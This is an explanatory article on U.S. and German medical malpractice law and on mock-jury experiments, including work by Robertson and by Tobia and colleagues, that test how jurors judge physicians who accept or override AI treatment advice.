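# Christopher Robertson and mock-jury research on malpractice liability when physicians follow or reject AI advice

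## How malpractice law judges a physician who used AI

Medical malpractice is negligence by a health professional that injures a patient. In the United States, malpractice claims mostly fall under state law, and at trial a jury of lay people usually decides whether the physician was negligent. Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans, suggest diagnoses and recommend treatments. A physician can accept (act on) an AI recommendation or override (decide against) it, and either choice can end in injury. How would a jury judge the physician, and does the prospect of that judgment make physicians more or less likely to defer to AI?

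Christopher Robertson, a professor at Boston University School of Law, studies such questions partly through experiments in which participants judge simulated cases as jurors would. Robertson also co-wrote a 2025 article that explains to physicians how the legal test for negligence is changing.

### What the patient has to prove

A patient who sues must prove four things:

- **Duty:** the physician owed the patient care, which is normally true once treatment has begun.
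- **Breach:** the physician's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires of a physician in the circumstances.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the injury.
- **Damage:** the patient suffered actual harm.

The patient must show that each element of the claim is more likely than not. A physician is not liable for a mistake that leaves the patient unharmed, or for a death that follows faultless treatment. AI can complicate causation, since it may be hard to show what an opaque system contributed to the outcome, but most of the legal argument about AI concerns breach.

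The judge decides questions of law, rules on which evidence the jurors may hear, and can end a case before trial if the patient's evidence is too thin. Lay jurors do not know what a competent oncologist does, so the patient ordinarily needs an expert witness to testify that the care fell short. The physician's side hires its own expert, and the jurors decide which of the two paid experts gives the more persuasive account of reasonable practice, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In Germany, by contrast, courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Many American claims never reach a jury because the parties settle or the judge ends the case.

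The record gives physicians little reason to fear juries, though they tend to. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, reviewed studies that compared verdicts with the opinions of physicians who had assessed the same cases. Patients won only about half of the cases the reviewers thought they should win, and about a third of the toss-ups. Juries disagreed with reviewers in 10 to 20 percent of the cases rated as weak, less often than physician reviewers typically disagree with one another. Peters concedes that some of this could reflect which cases go to trial, but the pattern holds across different kinds of study. Jurors who cannot choose between the experts seem to find for the physician.

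### Customary practice and reasonable care

States define the standard of care in two main ways. Under a customary-practice test, the jury asks what physicians usually do for a similar patient. Under a reasonable-care test, the jury asks what a reasonable physician would have done, and usual practice is evidence but not conclusive.

In ordinary negligence law, following common practice is not a complete defense. Judge Learned Hand explained why in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, writing that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting new devices. Twentieth-century courts made an exception for medicine, reasoning that jurors could not evaluate medical methods and that physicians, unlike manufacturers, would put patients' interests first. Some courts took the exception a long way. One Wisconsin decision, which the state's supreme court affirmed in 2017, held that customary care need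 not be scientifically tested or proven effective.

Peters, who advised the drafters of the new standard described below, thinks the custom test is flawed because it protects physicians who stick with obsolete methods and exposes early adopters of better ones to liability. Custom can also be slow to change. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict glucose control reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests. This matters for AI because a recommendation that improves on usual practice is, by definition, not yet customary.

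Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000, and nine more that had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard. According to a 2023 memorandum that Peters cites, model jury instructions in a majority of states now use reasonable-physician language or something close to it. The two tests also differ less in court than on paper. Few experts know what fraction of physicians would have done what the defendant did, and courts in states that rely on custom often let them testify simply that the care was or was not "acceptable".

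### The 2024 restatement

The American Law Institute is a private organization of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. It publishes "restatements", which set out the common law of a field and sometimes influence how it develops. In May 2024 its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 defines the standard of care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar ..." in similar circumstances.

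In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, published in *JAMA*, Aaron, Robertson, King and Sage (2025) describe a shift away from strict reliance on custom and toward reasonable, evidence-based care. Prevailing practice still counts, but a jury can sometimes override it where it falls short of contemporary standards. They warn that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

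This gives juries less freedom than it may seem to. Hall (2026), one of the restatement's three surviving drafters, stresses in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that the standard is still the profession's own. If professionals agree on how something should be done, jurors may not second-guess them. Jurors can still reject a common practice, but only on evidence that physicians themselves consider it substandard. Aaron, who is both a physician and a lawyer, said in an interview, Medical Economics' *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025), that liability for something every physician does remains very unlikely, and becomes more likely only where a group of physicians thinks the practice unreasonable.

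The restatement also gives clinical practice guidelines more weight when they support the physician than when they support the patient. Hall illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A federal task force advises low-risk women to have a mammogram every two years. Suppose a physician follows that advice, a patient turns out to have advanced cancer 20 months after her last scan, and her expert testifies that annual scans are better. The physician can get the case to a jury by relying on the guideline alone, without hiring an expert. But if the patient has no expert and relies only on a different guideline that recommends annual scans, her claim fails. The reasoning is that medicine often allows several acceptable approaches and a physician need only follow one of them to avoid negligence, so departing from another proves little.

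Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, both plaintiffs' lawyers, object that this rule is unfair to patients and has little support in case law. Hall concedes that it rests more on general principles than on extensive precedent, but replies that a guideline is never conclusive and that the patient's expert can still challenge it.

Applied to AI, the guideline rule would do more to protect physicians who accept AI advice than to punish those who override it. If a medical society recommended a particular system in an authoritative guideline, a physician who accepted that system's advice as the guideline directed would have a ready defense. A patient whose physician overrode the advice would still need an expert to testify that the override was incompetent.

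A restatement becomes law in a state only to the extent that the state's courts adopt it, and Aaron and colleagues expect states to do so at different times and to varying degrees.

### The argument that AI is safest as confirmation

W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, three scholars of health law, published the most influential analysis of AI and malpractice in *JAMA* in 2019, before the restatement. They considered a physician who must choose between standard care, the treatment physicians usually give such a patient, and nonstandard care. Their example, which later experiments borrowed, is the dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the recommendation is right or wrong for this patient, and the physician accepts or rejects it, which gives eight combinations.

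The table assumes that only two treatments are available, that exactly one would help, and that nonstandard care counts as a breach.

| AI recommends | Advice is | Physician | Care given | Injury | Breach | Liability likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Accepts | Standard | No | No | No |
| Standard care | Right | Overrides | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Standard care | Wrong | Accepts | Standard | Yes | No | No |
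| Standard care | Wrong | Overrides | Nonstandard | No | Yes | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Accepts | Nonstandard | No | Yes | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Overrides | Standard | Yes | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Accepts | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Overrides | Standard | No | No | No |

Four combinations involve an injury and four involve a breach, but only two involve both. In one, the AI correctly recommends standard care and the physician rejects the advice. In the other, the AI incorrectly recommends nonstandard care and the physician follows the advice. The result in the last column depends only on which treatment the patient received and how it turned out, not on what the AI recommended. The physician is liable only when nonstandard care injures the patient.

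Suppose an AI system recommends nonstandard care and has a 90 percent chance of being right. If the physician accepts the recommendation, the patient has a 10 percent chance of injury, and the physician is liable for any injury. If the physician overrides it, the patient has a 90 percent chance of injury, but the physician faces no liability. On these assumptions, overriding the AI is legally safer unless the AI is always right.

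Price and co-authors therefore gave the advice that made their 2019 article well known. As Ridley reported in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that the "safest" way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool" for decisions physicians would have made anyway. They did not present this as a good outcome, because physicians would then reject some recommendations that would have helped their patients. In *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), Price, Gerke and Cohen added that fear of liability for departing from standard practice would probably slow the adoption of AI overall.

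The analysis is deliberately simplified, and its weakest assumption is that nonstandard care always counts as a breach. Most courts accept that medicine can have "two schools of thought", and they protect a physician who follows the practice of a respectable minority. A physician who accepted nonstandard AI advice could therefore escape liability if enough competent colleagues relied on the same system. The restatement's definition might also help the physician, since peers can regard unusual care as competent. The argument is also about doctrine, which jurors apply through their own sense of what is reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that lay people do not judge such cases as the argument predicts.

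### Does better accuracy create a duty to follow?

So far, physicians who reject AI advice seem safe from liability when they provide standard care. That could change if AI became clearly better than physicians, as it already is in some tests. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its diagnostic system was up to 85 percent accurate on a set of case studies where experienced physicians scored less than a quarter of that.

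Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that such results do not by themselves make it negligent to override a machine. Berz writes about English law, under which a physician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. The restatement's test is similar, so much of Berz's reasoning applies to it too.

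An AI system that outperforms the average physician may not outperform a particular physician treating a particular patient. It may do well overall but badly for people with rare conditions, or for racial minorities underrepresented in the training data. A physician who cannot see why the system produced its answer has little basis for judging whether the patient is one of these exceptions.

One could reply that physicians routinely prescribe drugs based on average results. Berz answers that drug trials must meet clear standards of safety and efficacy, and that the validation of medical AI does not yet offer the same assurance. The distinction is fair, but it makes the argument depend more on the current state of testing than on any permanent feature of statistics.

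Berz accepts that a duty could arise, but only if the system had regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and output that a clinician can interpret. Under those conditions, a physician who overrides the system should be ready to give a reason beyond unease, such as a patient who differs from those the system was built for. Accepting the advice is not an automatic defense either, because a physician who follows output that contradicts the other clinical evidence may be negligent for doing so.

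Others expect the law to move further. Michael Froomkin and co-authors, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law will require their use in some fields. Gerke, who helped write the confirmatory-tool argument, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that confirmation is still the safest use "for now", but that jurors may come to regard following AI as the reasonable choice even where it departs from traditional care. A feature in Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups that Gerke's team held with 18 American and European surgeons, who did not consider AI part of today's standard of care, though many thought it would become part of it.

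If the standard shifts, protection for physicians who accept AI advice will probably come before liability for those who override it. The respectable-minority rule starts to protect physicians who rely on an AI system once some competent physicians do so. It also continues to protect physicians who keep to the older practice, until hardly any competent colleagues would defend that practice. The standard is also likely to change one application at a time, so overriding an AI system might be risky when reading mammograms but still unremarkable when choosing a chemotherapy dose.

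### How little the courts have decided

Nearly all of this is prediction. In 2019 Price and co-authors found essentially no case law on medical AI. For a study published in January 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford analyzed more than 800 injury cases involving AI or conventional software, inside and outside health care. The cases mostly provide analogies from injuries that ordinary software caused. In *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, a Stanford Health Policy interview about the study, Mello described the signals specific to AI as "pretty faint". The study is now almost three years old, and courts may have ruled on the question since. Mello and Guha also found presentations in which attorneys were already strongly warning clients about the liability risks of AI, and Mello worries that such advice will keep physicians from using tools that could help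 their patients.

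## Robertson's jury experiments and his work on medical AI

Because there are so few court decisions, most of the evidence about how jurors would treat a physician who used AI comes from experiments. Robertson has run jury experiments on malpractice and has separately studied how patients feel about medical AI. He appears not to have published a study that combines the two by asking mock jurors to judge a physician who accepted or overrode AI advice. No such study is among the publications and working papers listed in his February 2025 curriculum vitae (Robertson, 2025) or on his Boston University profile page, *Christopher Robertson*, as of August 2026. A team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University ran the experiments that made the news in November 2026, which Bettelheim (2026) described in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

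Robertson's jury experiments are still a good introduction to the method, and they say something about what sways jurors in a malpractice case.

### How a mock-jury experiment works

Real verdicts are a poor guide to what influences jurors. Most claims settle, as Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes, and the cases that reach a verdict differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor. If physicians who overrode AI lost more often in court, it might be because their patients had worse injuries or better lawyers.

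An experiment avoids this problem by giving participants versions of the same case that differ in one fact, such as whether the physician followed the advice. A computer randomly assigns each participant to a version, and everyone answers the same verdict question. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in age, politics and trust in doctors. If their verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the changed fact is the likely cause. Tobia and colleagues used this design in their AI study, in which each participant read one of four versions.

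Chance can affect the results more when there are fewer participants. If about half the people who read a version find the physician negligent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 readers and about 4 with 500. A study with small groups can therefore miss a real effect or make a modest one look large.

### Blinded experts and damages demands

Robertson's best-known jury experiment concerns the paid experts on whom malpractice trials depend. Each side hires its own experts, so jurors have reason to suspect that their opinions were bought. In 2010 Robertson proposed a remedy called blind expertise, in which an intermediary chooses a qualified expert and pays them to review the case without revealing which side asked. If the opinion is favorable, the side that requested it can present the expert at trial as someone who did not know which side the opinion would help.

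Robertson and David Yokum tested the idea in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Jurors' Verdicts* (2012). A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a staged malpractice trial in which two medical experts testified. In some versions the patient's expert was blinded, in others the physician's expert was, and in the control version neither was. The experiment also varied whether the judge explained blinding to the jurors.

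Robertson and Yokum wrote negligent care into the case, but only 46 percent of jurors in the control version found the physician negligent. That fits Peters's finding that real juries tend to favor physicians. Presenting a blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of winning the verdict. Doubling the odds of a negligence finding would raise the rate from 46 percent to about 63 percent, and halving them would lower it to about 30 percent. Blinded experts also moved the simulated damages awards by more than $100,000. These figures are imprecise because the 275 participants were split among several versions, but the effect was in the expected direction for both sides.

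The result suggests that AI output could influence jurors at trial, because they might treat it as the opinion of an expert with no stake in the case. An AI system that flagged a tumor did so before anyone was injured or hired a lawyer, and the patient's lawyer would certainly encourage jurors to see it that way. However, a blinded expert can explain an opinion and answer questions about it, and many AI systems can't. Robertson and Yokum did not test whether jurors see AI this way. If they do, its output would be similar to a blinded expert's testimony, either against a physician who overrode a correct warning or in favor of one who accepted mistaken advice.

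Robertson's next malpractice experiment examined the size of damages awards. In *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (2016), John Campbell, Bernard Chao, Robertson and Yokum showed mock jurors a shortened malpractice trial, with the same injury in every version. The patient's lawyer asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for pain and similar losses that have no market price. The defense ignored the demand, attacked it as outrageous, or suggested a much lower figure. Jurors who heard the larger demand awarded far more, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. A physician's exposure depends on the size of the award as well as the chance of losing, so an experiment that measures only findings of negligence captures only part of that exposure.

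An experiment outside medicine is also relevant to how courts might handle AI evidence. New Jersey had adopted an instruction that warns jurors about the weaknesses of eyewitness testimony. Athan Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson found in 2015 that it made mock jurors trust eyewitnesses less across the board, but no better at telling strong identifications from weak ones. A similar warning that AI systems make mistakes might lead jurors to discount an excellent system as heavily as a poor one. That would help physicians who override AI and hurt those who rely on it.

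### The case for jury experiments, and the doubts

Chao, Robertson and Yokum argued for using such studies in litigation in *The Case for Scientific Jury Experiments* (2024), published in the magazine *For the Defense*. Robertson had a commercial interest in the subject because he was a founding partner, from 2016 to 2024, of HUGO Analytics, which provides experimental jury research to litigators. Still, the basic argument for experiments is sound. A lawyer who presents a case to a dozen people in a conference room learns which points confuse or anger them, but can't estimate the chance of winning from so few people. And if everyone hears the same presentation, the lawyer can't tell what difference any one argument made.

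Critics of mock-jury experiments usually question their realism. Many experiments give participants a page or two of text or a short video, while a real trial can last for days. Online participants are volunteers, often paid, and some barely read the material. Lawyers have not questioned them or removed any from the panel, and their verdict does not affect a real patient or physician.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. If online participants are harsher on physicians than real jurors are, they should be harsher in every version, so the comparison between versions can still be valid even though the percentages are wrong. A finding that 46 percent of mock jurors blamed a physician is therefore a poor forecast of a real trial, but the effect of blinding on their verdicts is more likely to hold there.

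In a one-page case about AI, participants can easily notice that the physician rejected the AI's advice, and they may guess that this is the point of the study. In a week-long trial, jurors would also have to consider medical records, sympathetic witnesses and the physician's own explanation. Short materials may therefore exaggerate the effect of AI advice. They also tend to leave out the experts, who would tell jurors at a real trial whether a competent physician could have overridden the system. Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers behind the first AI experiments, similarly warned in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* (2021) that liability also depends on expert testimony and on how jurors interact at trial.

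Most of these studies leave out that interaction and record what individuals think before any discussion. Deliberation might correct misunderstandings, or let one confident juror with a view about AI persuade the rest. It might also magnify small differences. If 12 jurors each formed a view independently, and each had a 46 percent chance of favoring the patient, as in the blinded-expert example, a majority would favor the patient before deliberation about 28 percent of the time. With the example's other figure, 63 percent, a majority would do so about 74 percent of the time. If early majorities usually prevail, a 17-point gap between individuals would become a gap of about 46 points between juries. This is only an illustration, because real jurors hear the same witnesses and so their views are not independent. But it shows that studies of individuals could understate an effect as easily as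 overstate it.

Robertson did some work on this problem in a 2016 book chapter with Megan Wright and Yokum, which covers how mock juries, as well as individual mock jurors, assess blinded experts. An AI experiment with deliberating groups would cost more than one with individual jurors, because each group of 12 yields only one verdict.

### Would patients choose the AI?

In Robertson's main experiment on medical AI, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in 2023, participants were asked to imagine being patients. The study was motivated by the worry that patients may refuse AI even where it is more accurate than a physician, and be sicker as a result. In *Diverse Patient Attitudes Towards AI in Healthcare*, a slide presentation of the study, Robertson, Woods and colleagues also noted that physicians may face liability whether or not they use AI.

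The team developed its case descriptions with physicians and tested them in interviews with 25 patients. In one version, the participant feels tired, has aching joints and notices unexplained bruises. A primary care physician says these are warning signs of leukemia and offers a choice between seeing Dr. Williams, a specialist trained to diagnose leukemia, and going to a clinic called Med-X, where a nurse draws blood and an AI system does all the analysis. The main question was which one the participant would choose.

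The experiment varied eight features of the story, each of which took one of two forms:

- The illness was leukemia or sleep apnea.
- The physician either said that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists, or said nothing about accuracy.
- The clinic did or did not offer a 45-minute interview with a counselor who would listen to the patient.
- The AI's advice was or was not described as tailored to the patient using 36 measurements.
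- The AI was or was not described as tested for racial bias.
- The AI was or was not described as free of financial bias.
- The physician either promised to explain the results and incorporate them into a final opinion, or said they would arrive as an electronic message.
- The physician either left the choice open or said that the AI clinic was the usual recommendation and already had appointments available.

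This is called a factorial design. Eight features with two forms each make 256 possible stories, too many to compare one by one. But each feature takes each form in about half of the stories, so the researchers can estimate its effect by comparing participants who read one form with those who read the other.

After weighting to match the US population, 53 percent of participants chose the specialist and 47 percent chose the AI. More people chose the AI when the physician said it was proven more accurate, when the clinic promised to listen, and when the physician steered them toward it. The slides list reassurances about bias as another possible way to increase that share. The physician's promise to incorporate the results did not increase it.

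That last result can't show whether patients would accept AI more readily with a physician overseeing it. The physician promised to explain the results "from either clinic", which made the specialist more attractive too and gave participants no particular reason to switch to the AI. The steering version combined a personal recommendation, an established habit of sending patients to Med-X, and an easier appointment, and any of the three could have produced the result.

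Robertson and colleagues describe hesitancy about AI as "very substantial" and "robust against manipulation", though a reader could as easily be struck that nearly half the public would let a machine diagnose them with no specialist involved. Black participants were less likely to choose the AI and Native American participants more likely. Forty-two percent of participants who said religion was important to them chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who said it was not. The team acknowledges that participants were only imagining an illness, and that the study covered two conditions and measured opinion at a single moment. Opinions may well have changed since 2023, as people now use AI much more.

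These numbers don't predict how juries would decide. A patient choosing a clinic does not know how things will turn out and can go by personal comfort. One participant, for example, preferred the specialist because of having many questions to ask. A juror has to decide whether somebody else behaved competently, after an injury has already happened. The choice also differs because the physician in a malpractice case normally has the AI's advice and makes the decision.

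The two attitudes can even conflict. Someone who would never go to Med-X might still blame a physician for ignoring an AI system that correctly flagged a cancer, believing that a careful doctor should have checked, and a person happy to use Med-X might forgive an override that the physician could explain. Evidence that the AI is highly accurate made patients more willing to use it. The same evidence could plausibly make jurors harsher on a physician who overrode the AI, but a separate experiment would have to test that.

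The differences between groups could matter in choosing a jury. Judges often ask prospective jurors whether they can set their opinions aside, but Robertson, Yokum and Matt Palmer argued in a 2019 article, *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, that people are bad at judging this about themselves. A juror with strong feelings about AI might sincerely promise to be fair and still be swayed by those feelings.

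### AI that prescribes

In 2026, Robertson published two articles on AI in *JAMA*: *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, with Sofia Palmieri and Glenn Cohen, and *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, with Daniel Aaron, who also co-wrote the 2025 article on the standard of care. Mock jurors have so far judged physicians who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. If an AI system prescribes a drug and no physician reviews the prescription, there is no such decision to judge, and an injured patient would have to seek compensation from the company that built the system or the clinic that offered it.

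## Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's experiments on accepting or rejecting AI advice

The 2019 legal argument implies that a physician who gives standard care is safe from liability whatever the AI recommended. In March 2020, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer ran the first experiment on whether potential jurors would agree. They later repeated it with colleagues in the United States and Germany.

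### The chemotherapy case

Tobia and colleagues took their ovarian cancer case from Price, Gerke and Cohen's article instead of writing their own, which they might have slanted toward their hypothesis. The patient's hospital routinely uses an approved system called Oncology-AI, which recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one of the four resulting versions.

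Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician in similar circumstances could have made the same treatment decision. The researchers took a higher rating to mean a lower risk of liability, although participants did not give verdicts.

The team sought 2,000 US adults, representative by age, race and sex, and 2,060 completed the survey. It then dropped 693 who failed comprehension questions and 11 for other reasons, such as taking the survey twice, which left 1,356.

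| AI recommends | Physician | Care given | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard | 401 | 5.77 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | Nonstandard | 360 | 5.09 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | Standard | 284 | 4.55 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Nonstandard | 311 | 3.87 |

Jurors rated the two physicians who accepted the AI's advice higher than the two who rejected it. If jurors had cared only about whether the care was standard, the first and third rows would have the highest ratings.

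The comprehension checks seem to have removed more people from some versions than others. If the computer assigned about 515 people to each version, the checks removed about 22 percent of those who read that the physician accepted standard advice and about 45 percent of those who read that the physician rejected nonstandard advice. Perhaps the second story is harder to follow. These uneven losses may have made the groups less comparable, but Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold without the exclusions.

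### Why rejecting unusual advice gave little protection

Accepting the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points on average, and giving standard care raised it by 0.68. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a physician who accepted got both increases, so the rating was 1.90 points higher for accepting than for rejecting. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, a physician could get only one of the increases, and accepting was rated 0.54 points higher because following the AI added more than giving standard care.

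The main statistical test was an analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with the variation within them. The physician's decision had a clear effect (F = 167.71), and that effect depended on which dose the AI recommended (F = 51.68). Chance alone would produce differences that large less than once in 10,000 tries. The second figure also measures the effect of standard care, because the patient gets standard care only when the physician accepts standard advice or rejects nonstandard advice. The AI's recommendation had no detectable effect by itself (P = 0.95).

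Before collecting data, the team described four patterns it might find. Jurors might want physicians to follow the AI, follow standard care, do both, or use their own discretion. The results fit the pattern in which jurors want both. When the AI's advice conflicted with standard care, the ratings had a single peak. They should have clustered around two different values if one group cared only about the AI and another cared only about standard care. When asked directly, 77 percent of participants rated both the AI's advice and standard care at or above the midpoint of importance.

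The team had also predicted that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice would score about the same, meaning that they would differ by less than half a standard deviation. The 0.54-point gap was significantly smaller than that (P = 0.007), but also significantly greater than zero (P < 0.001). Half a standard deviation is roughly 0.9 points here, a generous allowance on a seven-point scale, so the 2020 result is more accurately described as a slight advantage for accepting the advice than as no difference.

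Participants also judged whether most physicians would have made the same decision, and their answers followed the same pattern. These answers suggest that lay people take an AI recommendation as a clue to what physicians normally do, at least when no expert tells them otherwise. This matters in states that still define the standard of care by custom.

### Was the AI wrong?

Every patient in the experiment was harmed. When the physician accepted the AI's advice, the recommended dose injured the patient, so the advice was wrong. When the physician rejected the advice, the patient never received the recommended dose. Tobia and colleagues treat the rejected advice as correct, which follows if exactly one of the two doses would have helped. In a real case, both could fail, because the lower dose might not stop the cancer and the higher one might be toxic.

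Advice that turned out wrong may have been sound when the AI gave it. A recommendation with a 90 percent chance of success still fails for about one patient in ten.

No version of the experiment shows a physician accepting advice that works or rejecting advice that would have failed. Medical Economics (2025), summarizing Gerke's comments on the experiment, reported that potential jurors approved of following a "correct" AI recommendation, but the AI was wrong in both versions where the physician followed it.

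This leaves two explanations for the low ratings of physicians who rejected advice. Participants may give weight to advice because it comes from AI, or they may dislike seeing a physician ignore any warning that proves right, including one from a colleague. Tobia and colleagues infer that lay people are not strongly averse to algorithms in medicine, but that is hard to establish without a version of the experiment in which a human gives the advice. Tobia said in an interview, *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia* (2021), that the team was already working on a comparison of AI and human advisers.

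The distinction matters less for predicting malpractice cases, because when a physician rightly overrides an AI system, there is usually no injured patient who could sue.

### The chance of harm

A physician's legal risk is the chance of harming the patient multiplied by the chance of being held liable if harm occurs. The experiment measured only the second probability. Herrmann, a nuclear medicine physician, suggested to Stremitzer that the lesson was to follow the AI. Stremitzer agreed in general, but told Buvat and colleagues that a doctor with strong reason to think the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because a doctor who prevents the harm also avoids being held liable for it.

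When the AI's advice is nonstandard, the result removes much of the conflict between the physician's interests and the patient's. According to the 2019 argument, overriding the AI is legally safer even when it is right 90 percent of the time. But if jurors are about equally likely to blame the physician either way, accepting that system's advice is nine times safer, because it causes a ninth as much harm as overriding it.

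Standard advice is more troubling because it could make the treatment that seems worse for the patient legally safer for the physician. The ratings don't convert into verdicts, but suppose juries would hold 30 percent of physicians liable when accepting standard advice leads to harm, and 60 percent when rejecting it does. If a physician believes the standard dose has a 40 percent chance of harming a particular patient and the alternative a 25 percent chance, accepting the advice carries a 12 percent risk of liability and rejecting it a 15 percent risk.

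### Judges, experts and settlement

Price, Gerke and Cohen wrote a commentary for the same issue of *The Journal of Nuclear Medicine*. They thought the study was well designed and accepted that AI might be closer to the standard of care than they had assumed. But they questioned how much jurors' attitudes determine what happens to physicians.

The most serious doubt concerns the experiment's most surprising result, which may have the least effect in court. Participants gave the second-lowest rating to the physician who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care. But if the care was indisputably standard, a judge would normally rule for the physician before any juror heard the case. The respectable-minority rule gives this physician further protection.

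That protection depends on everyone agreeing about what standard care is. The experiment specified which dose was standard, but opposing experts often disagree about that, and they can disagree about basic facts too. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, cite a study of asbestos litigation in which radiologists hired by plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9 percent of the time, while a panel reviewing the cases for defense lawyers found them 4.5 percent of the time. When experts disagree this much, a judge would have trouble declaring the matter beyond dispute, and jurors' attitudes to AI would matter again.

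Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that real jurors would hear one expert argue for taking the AI's advice and another argue against it. They suggest testing whether lay people tend to side with the pro-AI expert. If so, testimony might strengthen the effect they found. If the two experts cancel each other out, jurors might rely on the attitudes that the experiment measured.

Price and co-authors also raise limits common to mock-jury research, including that few cases reach a jury and that real jurors deliberate after a judge has instructed them. The two teams largely agree that juries still influence settlements, because lawyers settle cases partly according to what they think a jury would do.

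Another question in the commentary is whether a physician would be better off without AI. The experiment has no version without AI, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether buying an AI system would increase or reduce its physicians' exposure to liability. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this.

### The experiment in Germany

Stremitzer had told Buvat and colleagues that it would be interesting to repeat the study with European judges, who decide cases that American juries would hear. Tacconelli and colleagues, whose team includes all three original researchers, chose German physicians instead, because court-appointed medical experts strongly influence the outcome of German cases.

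In September 2026, the team published results from surveys of US and German adults in 2023 and of physicians at four German university hospitals in 2023 and 2024. The surveys reused the chemotherapy case and its four versions. Lay participants imagined being jurors, and physicians imagined being the medical expert. The team told participants that the treatment had undoubtedly caused the patient's decline and that the only open question was whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

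Of the 4,961 participants, 2,808 met the inclusion criteria. The last two rows of this table are averages across the four versions, as in the sum above.

| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
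| Accepts nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Benefit of accepting AI advice | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Benefit of giving standard care | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Participants in all three new samples rated a physician who accepted standard advice above one who rejected it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap was 0.45 to 0.97 points among US adults, 0.27 to 0.76 among German adults and 0.14 to 1.30 among German physicians. For nonstandard advice, the difference in ratings between physicians who accepted it and those who rejected it was small enough in every sample to pass the team's equivalence test.

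Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American result as a replication. The order of the four ratings is the same, but the effects are much smaller. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. In 2021 the researchers had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, and the smaller gap is evidence against that. Americans had not necessarily become less impressed by AI, because the later study excluded nearly half of its US participants and the earlier one about a third. Still, a lawyer estimating the size of the effect today should not rely on the 2020 figures.

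The physicians' results suggest that the pattern is not limited to lay jurors. If anything, physicians accepted AI advice more readily than lay people did, rating the physician who chose the nonstandard dose as highly as the one who chose the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that physicians, like jurors, want both the AI's advice and standard care to be followed. The evidence that physicians want standard care followed is thin, because standard care had no statistically significant effect among them (P = 0.23). A rule of simply following the AI would fit their answers about as well.

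With around 60 physicians reading each version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The equivalence test for nonstandard advice only just succeeded (P = 0.04). *AI and Increased Medical Liability?* (Tacconelli, September 2023) had already reported the same pattern from 198 physicians, before the sample grew to 248. Adding participants after looking at the results makes borderline P values less trustworthy.

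Physicians were also more lenient overall, with ratings averaging about two-thirds of a point above those of US adults. German adults were slightly harsher than US adults. Tacconelli speculated that having lay jurors decide German malpractice cases would increase litigation pressure on physicians. In these data, who judged the case affected the general level of blame at least as much as it affected the response to AI.

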